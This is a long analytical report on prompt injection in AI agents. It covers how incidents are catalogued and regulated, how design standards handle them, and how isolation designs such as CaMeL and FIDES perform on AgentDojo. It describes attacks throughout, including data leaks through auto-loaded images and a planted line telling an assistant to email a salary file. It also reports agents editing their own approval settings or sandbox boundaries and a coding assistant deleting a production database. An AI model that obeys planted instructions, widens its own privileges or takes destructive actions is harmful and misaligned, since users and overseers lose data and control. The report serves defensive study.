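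Filing an injection that ends in a shell command under command injection is reasonable because it directs engineers to where ordinary code can block the attack. But anyone who searches the catalogue for prompt injection will miss it. Using CWE-1427 for every case would connect flaws by their root cause, but nobody can fix that cause, and an image leak would share a category with a hostile shell command even though the two need different controls. Engineers need to know both how the attacker's text got in and whether it did harm through a shell command, an image or some other route.

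### More records, with less added to them

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, 34.6 per cent more than in 2024. CVEs for all software rose by 17.9 per cent over the same period. The AI total is a poor guide to prompt injection, because about half of the 6,086 AI-related CVEs found from 2018 to 2025 concerned graphics processors and other hardware. The more relevant count, for agents, rose from 74 to 263 in a year, though many of those may be ordinary bugs.

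In Trend Micro's data, only 664 of the 6,086 records had a CWE type. The tenth most common type had 19 records, and CWE-1427 was not in the top ten. CWE-1427 is therefore rare partly because of how analysts classify injections, but also because some flaws never get a CVE and others get one without a CWE type.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to fill some of these gaps. Its National Vulnerability Database republishes CVE records and adds details that security teams use to decide what to patch first, such as severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST calls this enrichment. Submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and NIST has had a backlog since early 2024. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but could not clear the backlog.

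On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every flaw record. It now prioritizes flaws with the greatest potential for widespread impact and lists the rest as "lowest priority". It moved unenriched records published before March into a "Not Scheduled" category, and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one.

A new AI agent with a few thousand users is unlikely to qualify for priority from NIST unless attackers are known to be exploiting it, though NIST did not single out AI software. Without priority, the quality of the record depends on whoever submitted it. The DeepSeek-Reasonix record is fairly complete because the submitter, a vulnerability database called VulDB, supplied the versions, scores and weakness types. If a submitter leaves those out, a user can email NIST to ask for enrichment, but only if they know the record exists.

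Even when a flaw is fully recorded, a security team's scanner may miss it. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, by the security firm Expel, examines scanner coverage of AI-tool flaws with evidence of real attacks. Coverage was 100 per cent for Langflow, a tool for building agents, but 44 per cent for Claude products and 22 per cent for Hugging Face. The last two figures are each based on only three exploited flaws, which may not involve prompt injection.

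### Databases built for AI

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which has a much broader scope than the CVE system. It records any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI, from car crashes to deepfakes. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event. The editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, reaching incident number 1618 (Atherton, 2026). Some of those incidents were old, and the batch included a cluster of reporting from Kosovo, so the pace of new entries does not measure how often AI fails.

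The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates the same kind of work. Its monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the monitor contains 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), divides the coverage into 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks. It can show a policymaker which harms are gaining attention, but a developer could not use it to check an allow-list.

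Both collections contain little about causes because they depend heavily on the press. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that public databases hold mostly high-level information, while developers and the companies that deploy agents hold the detailed data. A news story about a leaking assistant may identify the company and the victims, but an investigator would need to see what text the assistant had read, which tools it could use and what requests it made to learn why it sent the data.

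The AI Incident Database can record a repeat as an "incident variant", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes as an event with similar causes, harms and system characteristics to an earlier one. The paper also proposes software to match new reports to existing incidents. It is hard to decide which causes are similar. If incidents are grouped by root cause, every prompt injection since 2022 could be a variant of the first. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many as an unresolved question.

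AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, is more technical. It aims to record the details others need to reproduce a failure in a specific model, and it grades reports by the strength of their evidence, from a handful of examples to a statistical test. Majumdar announced 277 new reports and a narrower focus on general-purpose AI in *What's New in AVID*. One report describes a prompt injection in the tool GPT Academic that let an attacker run code. Many of the others restate existing CVEs, which makes them easier to find but adds no new cases to the public record. AVID has stopped adding entries to its separate list of vulnerabilities because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

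MITRE's ATLAS is the most useful of these resources for someone designing a product. It organises attacks on AI systems by technique and supplies mitigations and case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that one phase of work added more than 45 techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. ATLAS now has monthly releases, and its first Rapid Response Report introduced a faster way to analyse new incidents. An engineer building an email assistant could look up a technique before launch instead of waiting for a researcher to find that it works on the product.

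MITRE also launched a private exchange in October 2024. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) reports that organisations that submit incidents can join a group that receives protected, anonymised data from others. This could reveal cases that companies would never publish. But MITRE does not seem to have published how many incidents members have shared, so outsiders cannot tell how much the exchange is used. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their work on ATLAS, many of them banks and security firms. Of these, only Microsoft has products in the record of image leaks. The other vendors in that record may take part in the exchange without public credit.

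*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the newest resource and the closest to a catalogue of repeats. It collected 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of source and, after merging duplicates, kept 487 records from 2022 to 2026, each with a link and a supporting quotation. The registry records how each attack got in, what kind of product it affected and whether it harmed anyone. It lists EchoLeak as a demonstration because there was no documented harm to a customer.

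Even this registry provides little evidence about controls, since the sources for 390 of its 487 records do not show how any safeguard performed. It also depends on the same few researchers as the rest of the public record. Rehberger's blog is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in the main sample, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts cannot be used to estimate failure rates or how well controls work. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

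The registry can still help people design tests. Its makers compared it with InjecAgent, a standard set of 1,054 simulated attacks on agents, and by their mapping those attacks represented only three of the registry's 12 kinds of product. A testing team could compare its own tests with the registry in the same way to find the products and outlets it had overlooked.

Low counts in these databases are hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would miss OWASP's latest top ten if the ranking used only raw incident numbers. OWASP says this is because "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but counts would also be low if fixes went unreported, flaws were filed under older CWE types, or databases relied on press coverage.

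### Reporting duties in law

Governments could require vendors to supply the missing information, but most AI laws require reports only after serious harm. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents": deaths or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Deadlines range from two to 15 days. A theft of personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights if the reporting duty covered the system involved. A researcher's demonstration would not need to be reported, because the definition mainly covers harm that has already happened.

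California's SB 53 is narrower. Its "critical safety incidents" include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. An AI office assistant sending a customer's files to a stranger would not normally qualify under either law.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer. From September 2026, its Article 14 requires manufacturers to notify authorities of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and of severe incidents affecting a product's security. The first warning is due within 24 hours. The duty doesn't require physical harm, so it could cover an attack like the one on Cline's users. The Act applies to software sold in the EU and the remote services it needs, so a chatbot available only as a website may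 fall outside it.

The duty to report active exploitation would not cover a flaw that only researchers have exploited, in their own tests, and almost every case in the public record is of this kind. Notifications go to authorities and do not automatically become public, so a competitor with the same flaw might never hear of it.

Older data-breach law has already produced a more informative disclosure. Meta's notice about the Instagram hijackings identified the missing check, which is what an engineer at another company would want to know. Meta had to file the notice because strangers had gained access to people's accounts, regardless of the technique they used.

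### The comparison with aviation

The AI Incident Database is modeled on databases in aviation and computer security. Aviation, however, combines its databases with legal protection and independent investigation. In the US, pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names before sharing reports. The regulator generally waives penalties when people promptly report unintentional violations. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and tracks whether recipients act on its recommendations.

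Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses. Prompt injection is a partial exception, because outside researchers publish so many near misses. Of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry, 285 are researchers' disclosures or demonstrations, and only five of those involved actual harm. The near misses that stay hidden are the ones companies find themselves, such as the image leak that GitHub was already tracking when Rehberger reported it.

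Engineers also have less protection than pilots when they report a mistake. MITRE's exchange offers anonymity, but neither MITRE nor the other database operators can promise that a regulator will waive a penalty. A company's lawyers may reasonably worry that a frank account of a leak will help a customer sue.

Root-cause analysis requires a vendor's internal data and cooperation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose a framework for investigating incidents involving AI agents that covers the model's training, the text and tools it had, and errors in how it interpreted its task. They note that a draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers committed signatories to include a root-cause analysis in their reports of serious incidents, which would go to authorities.

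Tracking whether vendors follow recommendations might have helped most at Microsoft. After EchoLeak, an independent investigator could have recommended that Microsoft review the rest of Copilot's allow-list, and kept the case open until it did. None of the AI databases appears to follow up with vendors in this way.

The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to try independent investigation of computer security incidents. The board published three reports before the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

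Aviation's methods would not solve every problem with AI incident records. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that its reports cannot show how often an event happens. Confidential reporting would therefore improve knowledge of what causes AI incidents more than knowledge of how often they happen. Aviation recommendations also carry weight partly because a regulator can ground an aircraft, while an incident database has no comparable power to delay the release of an AI agent.

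### How to measure an effect on repeats

A study of repeats would have to test products directly, because disclosures depend on which products researchers choose to examine. It could take a flaw with a known fix, such as data leaking through automatically loaded images, and run the same test on many products launched after the fix became public. The main result would be the share of those products that had the flaw.

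Researchers could test whether sharing incidents reduces repeats by sending a detailed alert to a random half of the vendors, testing all the products some weeks later, and then alerting the other half. Comparing vendors that use a database with vendors that don't would be misleading, because companies that join a scheme like MITRE's probably have larger security teams already. If the alert cut the share of vulnerable products from 20 to 10 per cent, the researchers would need about 200 products in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need the vendors' permission to test, and would have to report any flaw they found.

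They could then ask the vendors of the vulnerable products whether anyone responsible for the design had read the alert. If most had not, better distribution might reduce repeats. But a more complete database would probably change little if most had read it and released the product anyway. Google released Antigravity with flaws that were already public, which suggests that some vendors do this.

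## Have design standards changed what gets built?

Developers who never open an incident database may still have to complete a security checklist if a customer or auditor insists on it. Since 2023, security organisations and governments have published a lot of guidance that covers prompt injection. Most of it names the risk or recommends a practice without giving testers something specific to look for, and no law seems to require private vendors to follow any of it.

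### From a list of risks to a list of tests

OWASP published its first Top 10 for applications built on language models in 2023, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Prompt injection ranked first in that edition and in both later ones, for 2025 and 2026. Each entry describes a risk, gives example attacks and suggests remedies. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that OWASP's publications have no legal force on their own, though auditors and large customers treat them as a baseline.

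For the edition released in August, OWASP (2026) checked practitioners' votes against incident data for the first time. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the votes carried three-quarters of the weight. The remaining quarter came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. If OWASP had used only these records, prompt injection would have dropped off the list.

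"Excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third on OWASP's list. It covers models with more tools, permissions or freedom to act than their job requires. OWASP's general advice is now close to David C's at the NCSC: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", and build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

In December 2025 OWASP added a separate Top 10 for agents, which also names risks rather than setting requirements. OWASP (2025) lists two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find flaws, as contributors of guidance and feedback. A security leader from Amazon's cloud business also took part. So at least some people at two of the vendors with published leaks knew this material before it came out.

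NIST's main document, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, is voluntary and concerns how an organisation governs AI. NIST's taxonomy of attacks and its 2024 generative AI companion to the framework both describe indirect prompt injection. They give organisations common terms for the problem but little guidance on how to engineer a defence.

The most formal text comes from ETSI, a European standards organisation, which published a technical specification with 13 principles in April 2025. A revised version became a European Standard that December. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses "shall" for most of its provisions, which marks a requirement in a standard. Developers must limit an AI system's permissions to what its functions need, test it before release and publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. A companion document covers how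 to assess whether a product conforms. But none of the standard's provisions mentions indirect prompt injection, which appears only in the introduction as an example of how AI differs from other software.

The standard's "shall" requirements apply only to those who voluntarily claim conformity or promise it in a contract. European standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text nationally and withdraw conflicting standards, but that deadline did not apply to vendors. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body, EVS, lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard. The British government plans to align its voluntary code with the standard, according to Wired-Gov.

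In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains only recommended practices, including filters for injected instructions, a list of approved tools and human approval before an agent sends data out over a network. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An organisation that followed this advice literally would not connect an agent to its mail, which many of the products with published leaks are designed to do.

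The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is the common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its specification contains both firm rules and advice. The June 2025 version requires a tool server to reject access tokens issued for another service, which a tester can check. The specification also lists user consent to tool use as a principle, but acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce it. The detailed rules state only that a person "SHOULD" be able to refuse a tool request. A product must follow the message format to connect, but it can still connect if its developer ignores the advice on consent.

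OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) turns this kind of advice into tests. In describing version 1.0, OWASP classes its two Top 10 lists as "awareness" and AISVS as the source of detailed controls. The standard has 191 requirements at three levels of strictness, and OWASP suggests that most products in live use should meet at least the second. According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the chapter on MCP includes a list of permitted servers, a check of the access token on every request, and screening of tool responses for injected instructions. Beard's employer sells security assessments, so it gains if customers ask for these tests. A pass would also prove more for some requirements than for others. A tester can establish whether a token check works, but a product could pass a test of its tool-response screening and still miss an attack the tester did not try.

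### What OWASP found about agents in 2026

OWASP also publishes a survey of the field, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, which covers security, governance and regulation. The June 2026 version, 2.01, draws on CVEs, vendors' advisories and breach reports, and uses a tracking tool to follow 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents. The 2025 edition mostly described plausible threats, as Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* explains. The new edition also has a running tracker of incidents and exploits, according to Zenity's *Inside the OWASP State of Agentic Security & Governance*.

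The word "most" in Help Net Security's headline overstates the figure behind it. OWASP linked prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list for agents. That figure ignores how many incidents each category contains, so it doesn't measure the share of failures. It is therefore consistent with OWASP's finding two months later that prompt injection was rare in vulnerability databases. Some incidents in the survey were also not injections. In March 2026 attackers used a stolen publishing credential to release backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a component of many agent tools, and people downloaded them nearly 47,000 times in three hours. In 2025 a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database with no attacker involved.

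The survey's advisory counts need similar care. The workflow tool n8n had 57 security advisories, Claude Code 22 and AutoGPT 15. These totals can include ordinary bugs, and a project that discloses its flaws will look worse than one that fixes them silently.

Two of the CVEs in the survey are more informative because they involve controls that the guidance recommends. Cursor's allow-list let certain harmless commands run without approval, but an attacker who had tampered with the agent's working environment could make those commands run hostile code. Cursor would still pass a checklist that required only an allow-list. In OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, the agent's own output could move the boundary of its sandbox. Poireault reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP drew on attacks of both kinds to argue that allow-lists and sandboxes can fail when an agent issues the commands.

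### Three requirements against the record

If standards have influenced design, products launched after a requirement appeared should have the flaw it addresses less often. Three requirements are specific enough to compare with known cases.

**Outside images.** Microsoft restricted images in Bing Chat in June 2023. OWASP's 2025 edition, published in November 2024, included an example attack in which hidden instructions on a web page set off the leak. Invicti's account of the 2026 edition indicates that OWASP made the control more explicit more than three years after Microsoft's fix, by extending its entry on "improper output handling" to software that automatically fetches outside material named in a model's answer. *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*, a Japanese translation of a pre-release AISVS draft, is more direct and includes a test that model output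 cannot trigger automatic outbound requests, such as those made by automatically displayed images. Neither ETSI nor the Five Eyes agencies mention image loading.

Google released Antigravity with the leak a year after OWASP published its example. Notion's agents, OpenAI's expanded Codex and Copilot Cowork had it too. Anyone on those teams who had read the 2025 edition closely could have recognised the danger, but the edition evidently did not prevent these repeats. The more explicit wording of August 2026 came too late for all four. No product in the public record of image leaks launched after that date, but four months is too short to infer much from that.

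The agencies' advice on network traffic, which calls for human approval when an agent sends data out, might not have prevented the leak either. In an image leak, the user's browser makes the request while displaying an answer, and a product team could easily not count that as the agent sending data. Microsoft required approval before Cowork emailed other people, but the leak came through a message to the user.

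In May 2026, the Five Eyes agencies recommended that agents be unable to change their own privileges, and that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. Both rules address known failures. By August 2025, Rehberger had publicised that Amp and GitHub Copilot could edit their own approval settings. Three months later, Antigravity shipped with the model deciding by default which commands were safe. In the month the guidance appeared, Adversa AI showed coding assistants overwriting their own configuration. Because the guidance followed these failures, it is too early to judge its effect. A buyer could easily test a product against it by asking the agent to alter its own settings and seeing whether the software stops it.

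ETSI's requirement to publish a disclosure policy is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can look at a company's website. Piao and colleagues found no public way to report flaws at 96 of 264 AI companies in a study from the year ETSI's standard appeared. Repeating their count would show whether more companies now have one, although other pressures, including the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, could explain a rise. A policy achieves little if nobody competent reads the reports. Notion had a policy when PromptArmor's report about its image leak was closed as "Not Applicable".

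Some auditors do check how products display output. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, has a control for this, and myctrl.tools lists what it should include, such as blocking unsafe web addresses and displaying content securely. The typical evidence is a screenshot of the relevant code or settings, such as the content security policy. That would expose a vendor with no restrictions. But Microsoft could have produced such a screenshot for Copilot before EchoLeak, and so could Superhuman before its mail leaked through Google Forms. Both had allow-lists, but the permitted sites could be used to get data out. To find this flaw, an auditor would have to examine each permitted site or try to send data out through it.

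OWASP intends AISVS for audits and purchasing as well as design. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many contracts cite it or how many products have failed an assessment for loading external images.

### How much standards could achieve

A voluntary document can still give people shared terms for a problem. An appendix to the 2026 Top 10 maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including MITRE's catalogues and NIST's documents. A customer worried about "excessive agency" and an engineer who works from MITRE's ATLAS can use it to check whether they mean the same thing. This helps because one image leak may have several names and no CVE.

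Contracts can also make standards binding. The payment card industry did this for web security when it cited OWASP's guidance in PCI DSS, the rules that businesses must accept to take card payments. A shop that ignored the guidance then risked losing its ability to take cards. Large buyers of AI assistants could do the same by writing a few AISVS requirements into their contracts, which vendors would find harder to ignore than a researcher's report.

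The history of web security gives some reason for patience. Injection ranked first on OWASP's list of website security risks in 2010, 2013 and 2017, and had fallen to fifth by 2025. The ranking only compares risks with one another, however. David C credits the decline of SQL injection to tools that made the safe method the default. Standards may have helped create demand for those tools, but their effect is hard to separate from that of a decade of embarrassing breaches.

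The main weakness of the AI standards is that many provisions are too general for a product to fail. ETSI requires developers to ensure that AI systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". No product that reads untrusted text could meet a strict reading of this requirement, because nobody has a complete defence against prompt injection, but any vendor with some filters and a risk assessment could meet a loose one. Another provision lets operators weigh the cost of a control and their "corporate risk tolerance" when deciding how to treat a risk, so a company could identify the image leak, accept it and still have followed the process.

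One of ETSI's less technical provisions is stronger. It requires developers who cannot resolve a threat to tell the organisations that run the system, which must then tell the users. Prompt injection is clearly such a threat. Google listed Antigravity's known issues on a site for people who report bugs, which probably would not satisfy a duty to inform users. Following the provision would not have fixed any of Antigravity's leaks, but it would have given customers a better chance of learning about them before installing the product.

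Critics can also object that standards move too slowly, and for new outlets, such as an agent's ability to message its own user, a standard will usually arrive after the first failure. ETSI needed eight months to turn its specification into a European Standard, while seven of the projects in OWASP's survey released updates at least daily and one averaged a release every eight hours. But slowness does not explain why standards lack a specific remedy for the image leak, which has barely changed since 2023. ETSI and the Five Eyes agencies had more than two years to write down a known remedy, and they published general principles instead.

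## How do designs that isolate untrusted text work, and what do they stop?

Since 2023, researchers have developed designs that keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. This limits what a fooled model can do, as OWASP and the NCSC advise. These designs stop almost all the hijackings in the standard test, but agents that use them complete fewer tasks. Attackers can also still use untrusted text to change what an agent sends or reports.

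A single example helps show how the designs differ. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document Bob requested in their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. An attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to email the company's salary file to an outside address.

### An ordinary agent

When an ordinary agent retrieves the meeting notes, the software adds their full text to the conversation, so the attacker's line is in the same sequence as the user's request. If the model follows that line, it generates a request for the salary file and then one to send an email to the outside address. The software carries out both because they look like any other requests.

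The developer could have the software ask the user before it sends anything. That helps if the user reads each question, but people who have to approve everything soon start clicking "OK" without reading.

### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, runs the tools and keeps the untrusted text in named variables. Bob's request would go like this:

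1. The privileged model asks for the notes of the last meeting. The controller fetches them, stores them as `$VAR1` and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for Bob's address and the document's name. The controller gives the notes to the quarantined model and stores its two answers as `$VAR2` and `$VAR3`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the document named in `$VAR3` and email it to `$VAR2`. The controller fills in the real values and runs the tools.

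The attacker's line reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send email. Text from outside therefore cannot add a step to the plan, a property security researchers call control-flow integrity.

The property depends on the user's own words being trustworthy, which fails if the user pastes in text that an attacker wrote. It also depends on the controller never passing the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model, though Willison allowed an exception for answers that the controller can check against a fixed set of categories. He worried that developers would accidentally break this second condition as they added features, and he called his own solution "pretty bad" because it made assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use.

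The design also has a gap that he missed. The attacker can rewrite the planted line to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model then copies that address into `$VAR2`, and the controller sends the document there, even though the plan hasn't changed and the user wanted every step in it. The attacker can also influence which document is sent by corrupting `$VAR3` in the same way. Researchers at Google DeepMind described the gap in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, along with CaMeL, a system meant to close it.

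### CaMeL

CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write a complete program before any model reads the notes. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a similar request. For Bob's document, the program would look roughly like this:

```
notes = get_last_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
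name = ask_quarantined_model("Find the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The language is a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL runs it with its own interpreter, the software that carries out a program. For each new value, the interpreter records which values it came from. It also attaches capabilities, which are labels that show where a piece of data came from and who may read it. Outsiders may have written in `notes`, so the interpreter treats `notes` as untrusted, along with `address`, which came from `notes`.

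The interpreter checks a policy before each tool call. An email policy might allow messages to addresses the user already trusts and require approval for any others. If an attacker has substituted an address, the user sees it before the message is sent. A policy can also check whether the recipient is allowed to read the document. An attacker who changes the document's name could then get the salary file sent to Bob only if Bob was already allowed to see it.

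CaMeL provides control-flow integrity and checks the data that goes into each tool call. The check works only if the data is labeled correctly, the policies forbid the right things, and the interpreter tracks every way one value depends on another.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some information leaks. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if a bank balance is low. If the program changes the variable, CaMeL labels it as secret. If the program doesn't change it, the label stays public, even though the unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries programs that a policy has stopped, and these retries happen outside the part of the system that tracks data. Each stop can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated retries could reveal all of it. An attacker can't create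 a program that leaks in these ways by planting text, so these leaks probably matter less for everyday attacks than for CaMeL's claim to offer a guarantee.

Willison called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and he liked that it did not rely on more AI to detect attacks. As a side benefit, the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's device, so the company supplying the privileged model does not need to see the user's files.

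### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES. FIDES also labels data, but its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. An integrity label marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

Labels combine when data does. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only the people on both lists may read text drawn from both:

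{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

FIDES checks two basic rules before a tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if trusted data determined the choice of tool and its arguments. Data may be sent out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Developers can relax the first rule for specific arguments, for example by allowing untrusted text in an email but still requiring the recipient to come from trusted data.

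To handle Bob's request, the planner retrieves the notes, and FIDES hides their untrusted text in a variable. Fields that outsiders can't alter, such as a system timestamp, can stay visible. A quarantined model extracts Bob's address, which inherits the untrusted label. When the planner tries to send the email, FIDES blocks the call and returns the reason to the planner. The planner could then look Bob up in a company directory that only administrators can edit, and send the document to the address listed there if Bob is permitted to read it.

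The planner can open a variable and read the text inside, but doing so makes the whole conversation untrusted, which blocks most consequential actions from then on. To avoid this, the planner can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker can make the answer wrong, but one bit is too little to carry a new instruction. A developer may decide this is safe enough to let the planner act on the answer.

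Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means the agent cannot directly copy secret data somewhere an attacker can read it. The proof doesn't cover what an observer might infer from timing or from the order in which the agent calls its tools. Preventing such inferences would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. The design also assumes that the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the data is labeled correctly.

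### Six patterns and what each gives up

A simple product may not need a design this complex. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs that limit what an agent can do. All six require that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, cannot trigger a harmful action. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models.

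| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results | The model cannot read or reason about what it fetches |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | It cannot change the list in response to what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that need free text or a view across documents |
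| Dual LLM | One model plans with tools, and another reads untrusted text without them | The planner cannot see the material it is handling |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | The program must anticipate every case |
| Context-minimisation | The software turns the user's prompt into a query, then deletes the prompt | Later steps cannot use details of the original wording |

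The patterns differ in how much an attacker can still do. If a file-sorting assistant has committed to a plan that uses only the commands for finding and moving files, a hostile file can still make it find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. Under map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and assigns it a category, so a hostile file can affect only where the assistant puts that file.

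An action-selector is immune to instructions in fetched data because the model never reads that data. But the developer has to write every action in advance, and the file assistant loses most of its ability to judge what a file is about, which was the reason for using a language model.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, travel booking, a bank and the messaging service Slack. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and, by Costa and colleagues' count, 36 attacker goals. In runs that include an attack, the benchmark plants an instruction in data the agent will read while doing an ordinary task. Automatic checks then determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

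Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and an ordinary agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with and without the rules on tool calls. The percentages below show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the average is a simple mean of the four settings. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
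|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 | 0 |
| FIDES, no rules | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 21 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 0 |

The rules stopped every attack on both agents. Hiding untrusted text in variables provides much of the protection, since FIDES cut successful attacks from 152 to 21 even without the rules. Hiding the text also made the rules less restrictive in practice, because an ordinary agent becomes untrusted as soon as it reads an email, while FIDES can often finish the task without reading it.

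Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same rules. But it completed 34 percentage points fewer than the ordinary agent without those rules, which is the comparison a company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would make, because its existing agent has no such rules. The loss depends partly on the model. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41 per cent, because o1 was better at working with variables it could not read.

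The zero in the last column is also partly due to how the fields were labeled. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. Real developers can't label fields from a list of future attacks. If they trust a field that an outsider can edit, the rules will let through an attack placed there.

Much of the published evidence for CaMeL comes from runs without policies on data. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed in AgentDojo's banking setting. They built an alternative, LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every operation carries labels forward. A computer-checked proof shows that untrusted input cannot affect trusted results in any LLMbda program, except by stopping the program from finishing or where the program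 explicitly accepts untrusted data. With its checks always on, their banking agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attempts.

### Agents that use a screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents normally look at the screen before each action, but an isolated planner is not allowed to see it. In the CaMeL version, the planner writes a plan in advance with branches for what the screen might show. A quarantined model then describes the screen, a further check turns the description into a yes or no, and ordinary software follows the matching branch.

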